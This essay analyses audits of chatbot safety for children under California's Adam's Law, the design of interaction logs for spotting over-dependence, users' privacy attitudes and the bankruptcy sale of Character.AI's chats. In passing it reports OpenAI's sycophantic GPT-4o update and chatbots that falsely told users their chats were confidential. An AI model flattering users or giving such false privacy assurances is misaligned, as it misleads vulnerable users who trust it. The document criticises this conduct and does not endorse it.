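### Who pays the auditor

Of these laws, only Adam's Law requires a provider to commission an independent audit of its chatbot's safety for children. Existing products need one by January 2029 and every two years after that. The auditor can see all documents reasonably necessary for the audit, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury.

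The provider chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes to be rehired in two years has a reason to avoid upsetting the provider. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors from an approved list and charging providers a fee. The law also contains two versions of its audit section, and only one includes these independence rules. Which version applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, becomes law.

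The public will learn fairly little from the audits. Providers only have to publish a high-level summary, and the attorney general needs a specific reason to request the full report, which then stays confidential. Companies wanted this protection. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a group of trade associations argued that sharing audit reports with researchers and advocacy groups would expose sensitive business information. They also warned that publishing detailed risk assessments would discourage companies from being candid, because the documents could be used against them in court.

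A company that expects to be sued over every worrying internal finding may stop looking for problems, which is a reasonable argument for keeping audits confidential. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the auditor did a good job. A compromise would be to publish the test methods, error rates and main results while keeping trade secrets and users' messages confidential.

Cost is another objection. The Chamber reports that companies subject to audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to online platforms, have spent millions of dollars and found few qualified auditors. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $5 million audit every two years would cost 0.5% of revenue. A company of that size could afford this, but the same bill might put a start-up out of business.

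California therefore exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. The exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps, even though the two that Liao and colleagues tested were among the worst performers. A standard outside test with simulated users would cost small companies less, since Liao and colleagues ran theirs without help from the providers.

### How long a result lasts

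A chatbot may change soon after it is audited. Meta released eight versions of its characters in about nine months, a pace that would produce about 20 between two audits. Adam's Law requires an earlier audit only if the provider substantially modifies the product and its own risk assessment links the change to a higher risk for children. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably not have triggered an earlier audit, because the company's pre-launch tests generally looked good.

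Auditing every update in full would be slow and expensive. The Chamber already complains that businesses audited under European laws face a new audit as soon as the last one ends. It would be more practical for the auditor to approve a set of release tests and minimum scores, then receive the results for each new version. The auditor could also run a few unannounced tests on the public product between full audits.

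### What to audit against

The Chamber's strongest objection is that auditors need clear standards, and there is no agreed standard for how a chatbot affects children. The law's definition of harm includes severe and reasonably foreseeable emotional harm to "a reasonable child". Children differ greatly in age and resilience, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same product. An earlier version of the bill would have required the attorney general to set standards for auditors and procedures for audits, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law refers to "professional auditing standards", which don't define a safe level of emotional reliance.

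Existing audits disagree about follow-up questions. Chu and colleagues treat the decline in GPT-4.1's follow-up questions as a failure to stay engaged with people in distress. Common Sense Media criticises Claude for asking them in most exchanges, because in sensitive mental health conversations they can delay the move to real-world care. Vecchione and colleagues want fewer closing questions in long or repetitive conversations. Each position makes sense in some situations, but an auditor who only counted questions could fail a chatbot for asking them or for not asking them.

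Without an agreed standard, an audit can easily become a check on paperwork. An auditor could confirm that a provider has a policy against encouraging emotional reliance, has trained its staff and has tested the model, without learning whether teenagers see their friends more often. But many useful questions have factual answers that don't depend on a definition of healthy attachment, so the Chamber goes too far in concluding that third-party audits generally don't advance safety.

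An auditor could recalculate the provider's published rate of over-dependence and check the detector's errors on a new sample. Internal emails and test results could show whether anyone overruled a warning before a launch. The auditor could also trace 100 flagged accounts to see whether the chatbot's replies changed, whether a person reviewed the case and how long that took. A provider that flagged these users but helped none of them should fail the audit. To trace those cases, however, the auditor would need access to some of the most private conversations the company holds.

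## Interaction logs and who may read them

An auditor needs more than a transcript to trace a flagged account from the first warning to the provider's response. The data an interaction log holds besides the words largely determines what anyone can learn from it about over-dependence, and it also determines how much users stand to lose if someone else gets hold of the log. In November 2026, a bankrupt chatbot company offered its users' chats for sale.

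### What an entry should contain

The table shows an invented log entry for the user who keeps cancelling on their sister.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Account | Code 7F3C, in place of a name |
| Time | Tuesday 10 November 2026, 02:14 in the user's time zone |
| Visit | Fourth in 24 hours, opened from a notification |
| User's message | "Told my sister I'm ill again. Should I even answer her?" |
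| Model | Version 3.2, in use since 2 November |
| Instructions | Companion character "Ellis", revision 14 |
| Remembered facts | Sister's visit planned for Saturday; two earlier cancellations |
| Flags | Emotional deference, 8 out of 10 (threshold 7), detector version 5 |
| Action | Chatbot instructed to ask about the sister; no notice shown |

Anyone annoyed with a sibling could have sent the message, but the time, the number of visits and the earlier cancellations make a habit more likely. The notification matters because a provider that prompts people to chat at two in the morning is partly responsible for the visit.

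The model version lets an analyst check whether other people's visits also rose after 2 November. The instructions and remembered facts help explain the reply, since the same model can respond very differently when it plays another character or works from a mistaken memory. An entry can give the revision number of the instructions instead of the full text, but the provider then has to keep every old revision so that an analyst can look up "revision 14" later.

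Recording the detector's version helps distinguish a change in the user from a change in the detector. The last line shows whether the provider did anything, which the transcripts in the Brooks case couldn't show.

### Usage summaries for users and parents

Users can sometimes get copies of their own chats. While recruiting companion app users for their 2025 study, Hwang and colleagues found that only Replika and Character.AI let people export their data. Most people find a long export hard to read, though, and a chart would show them more quickly whether they are chatting more than they used to.

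A useful summary would show the number of visits, the hours of use after midnight and the change from the user's average three months earlier. Total time alone could mislead, as it can with break prompts. The provider should avoid presenting the figures as an achievement, because a message such as "You and Ellis have talked for 40 days in a row" is a login streak and rewards the habit.

None of the trials of chatbot use described so far tested whether such a summary changes behaviour, so the evidence for it is indirect. Some users do want the information, since a fifth of those in the Elon survey had asked an AI whether their use was healthy. But many of the teenagers who posted about quitting Character.AI deleted the app and then reinstalled it, so knowing about a problem is often not enough. A provider could test this by showing summaries to a random half of its users and comparing both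 groups' visits and time with friends three months later.

A parent could learn a good deal from the same chart without reading the conversations. If it shows four visits a night, the parent has a reason to ask the teenager how things are going. The full text would reveal more, including whether the teenager has stopped seeing friends, but it could also expose a teenager who confides in a chatbot because home isn't safe. OpenAI's announcement of its parental controls mentions no such chart. If a provider adds one, it should show the parent and the teenager the same information.

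### Researchers and the donated transcripts

Providers rarely give outside researchers their logs, so researchers ask users to share their own. Hwang and colleagues collected the transcripts for the taxonomy of 14 behaviours from adults in the United States, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person received $5 for a survey and another $15 if they shared their chat history. Those who preferred not to could submit a screenshot of their avatar to prove that they used a companion app.

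| Stage | People | Share of those surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 303 | 100% |
| Agreed to donate chats | 167 | 55% |
| Gave transcripts, not only screenshots of chats | 130 | 43% |
| Gave files with usable timestamps | 63 | 21% |

Each stage could make the remaining group less representative of companion app users. The study was open only to current users, so it missed anyone who had already quit, perhaps because the habit had become unbearable. It also required a computer with Chrome or Firefox, because the export tools worked only in those browsers. People with the most embarrassing chats also had the most reason to refuse the $15.

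Nguyen and colleagues describe the 130 donors as demographically similar to the full survey group, but in the published figures women made up 52% of those surveyed and 40% of the donors. That means roughly a third of the women gave usable transcripts, compared with just over half of everyone else. If women use companions differently or write about different things, the transcripts would under-represent those differences.

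It is unclear whether the donated chats over-represent or under-represent over-dependent users. Deeply attached users might refuse to share their chats because they are too private, or they might be proud of the relationship and glad to share them. The researchers could check this by comparing donors' scores with non-donors', because all 303 people answered the same questions about attachment and withdrawal before anyone analysed a transcript.

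The loss of timestamps most harms research on slow change, because without dates a researcher can't distinguish 50 messages sent in one evening from 50 spread over a year. The dated files have a separate problem. Hwang and colleagues report that 139 of the 167 people who shared their chats gave records covering more than a month. That leaves at most 28 people with shorter records, so more than half of any 63 donors should have records longer than a month. Yet the median for the 63 donors with dated files was a tenth of a day, or about two and a half hours. The two teams may have measured length differently, but until somebody reconciles the figures, the collection is weak evidence about how dependence develops.

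Donated chats also contain details about partners, relatives and friends, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, and these people never agreed to the donation. The researchers lightly paraphrased every quotation, which makes it harder to trace anyone through a search.

### Auditors and courts

Few auditors can see full logs today, although California's Adam's Law will require access for some audits of children's safety. An auditor who has access should choose which flagged accounts to trace, because a provider could pick ones it had handled well. The auditor should also open a few test accounts, note every reply and pop-up, and check that the log matches, because a log that looks complete but has missing entries is worse than one with obvious gaps.

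A transcript can show a court what a chatbot wrote to a particular person, such as Allan Brooks or Adam Raine. To judge what the company knew, the court would also need the flags, their dates and any response. This gives providers an incentive not to record warnings, since nobody can show that a company ignored a warning it never recorded.

Logs can also hurt the users whose chats they record. Someone who sues over psychological harm may have to let the company's lawyers search years of chats for other causes of their distress. A former spouse might ask for a user's chats in a custody dispute.

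### What users think happens to their chats

For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Some wrongly believed that the law protected these conversations like those with a licensed therapist. The interviewees also tended to treat emotional disclosures as less sensitive than financial or location data. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material, so they probably didn't attract only people who already worried about it.

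Users of companion apps seem warier, at least of the companies that run them. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (Chiu and Foote, 2026) reports interviews with 15 of them, mostly Replika users. Several found it easier to confide in a chatbot than in people they knew, because it wouldn't judge them. But many held some things back from the company and felt uncertain or powerless about what it did with the rest. One participant shared sexual matters and secrets, but only those in the "medium range".

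Users' privacy worries can grow as their relationship with a chatbot develops. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) describes users who came to see their chats as intimate records and asked about staff access, data breaches and the use of their chats for training. The paper draws on online posts, so it can't show how common these worries are.

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked 354 Americans to imagine a chatbot with one of nine controls. The ability to delete chats or an account most increased their willingness to use the chatbot for emotional support. It had a larger effect than keeping the processing on the user's device, which many found hard to understand. Participants still doubted that deletion would remove everything, including what the company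 had already inferred about them. A delete button that makes people feel safe may also increase over-dependence by leading them to confide more and become more attached.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The first bidder for its consumer platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million. The deal depended on a court order allowing the transfer of users' chats without their further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

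On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The company held the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). It had linked each chat to a profile and an IP address, along with risk scores for users it had flagged. Under the proposed terms, the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data. The attorneys general wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

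A provider may create a risk score as a safeguard, to decide who needs help, but a later owner could use it to find the people who are easiest to keep talking. Nguyen and colleagues raise the same concern about safety signals that a company stores in lasting profiles or reuses to increase engagement.

Users had also received false assurances from the product itself. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the Justice Department called the privacy policy "ambiguous" in a filing and quoted a chatbot that described itself as "a safe, confidential space". Jones (2026) writes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that a chatbot posing as a therapist told testers that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me". Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company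 had built its models and whether the company had the right to use the data.

The objections had some effect. The court appointed a privacy ombudsman, and the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder only after it named its backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. On 2 December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. Adults' data will move with the platform, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

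Character.AI disputes that this is a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the service and users will keep their characters and chat histories. This benefits attached users, since erasing every log would also have erased their companions, and people have grieved over much smaller changes. But the only protection in the announcement is the buyer's commitment to high privacy standards, and it doesn't mention a duty to honour deletion requests. The company can also exclude minors only if it knows who they are, so it could still transfer the chats of a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult.

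### Keeping less without losing the pattern

Deleting logs quickly is the simplest protection, but it removes the evidence of slow change. If someone's visits rise by 5% a week, the last week in four weeks of logs is only 16% above the first, which a busy month could easily explain. Over 26 weeks, visits more than triple. A provider could delete its safety copies of the text after 30 days and keep weekly totals of visits, late-night hours and flags for a year. This would preserve the trend, though nobody could later apply a better definition to the deleted messages. The totals would still be sensitive, as Character.AI's risk scores show.

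Companion apps pose a further difficulty because users expect the app to remember them. Deleting the provider's safety copies does little for privacy if the full history stays in the user's account. The provider can at least keep staff and advertisers out of that history and let users delete parts of it.

Redaction removes names, addresses and similar details but keeps the conversation. If a program replaces every name with "[person]", an analyst can no longer tell whether the user cancelled on one sister three times or on three colleagues once each. Consistent labels such as "sister" and "friend 1" would preserve that pattern but make the user easier to identify. Kwesi and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred personal attributes from ordinary text with up to 85% accuracy.

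If the chat history is stored only on the user's phone, a small detector there could look for signs of over-dependence and warn the user directly. Keeping the history on the phone also protects users well if the company is sold, as long as the chatbot runs on the phone too or the company deletes each message after replying. But changing phones could interrupt the record just as a habit was becoming visible. The provider couldn't count how many users were over-dependent unless phones reported totals, and an auditor couldn't check what the detector had missed.

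Secure research access limits research the least. Approved researchers analyse full histories on a protected computer and take away only totals, so they can follow people for years, test new definitions and, with consent, link the logs to surveys about friends and sleep. If the provider drew a random sample, the selection problem in donated transcripts would shrink, although asking for consent would reintroduce some of it. However, the provider would still hold the full histories, and its creditors could still sell them. A provider that keeps long histories for research should therefore store them separately, under terms that require deletion if the company changes ownership.
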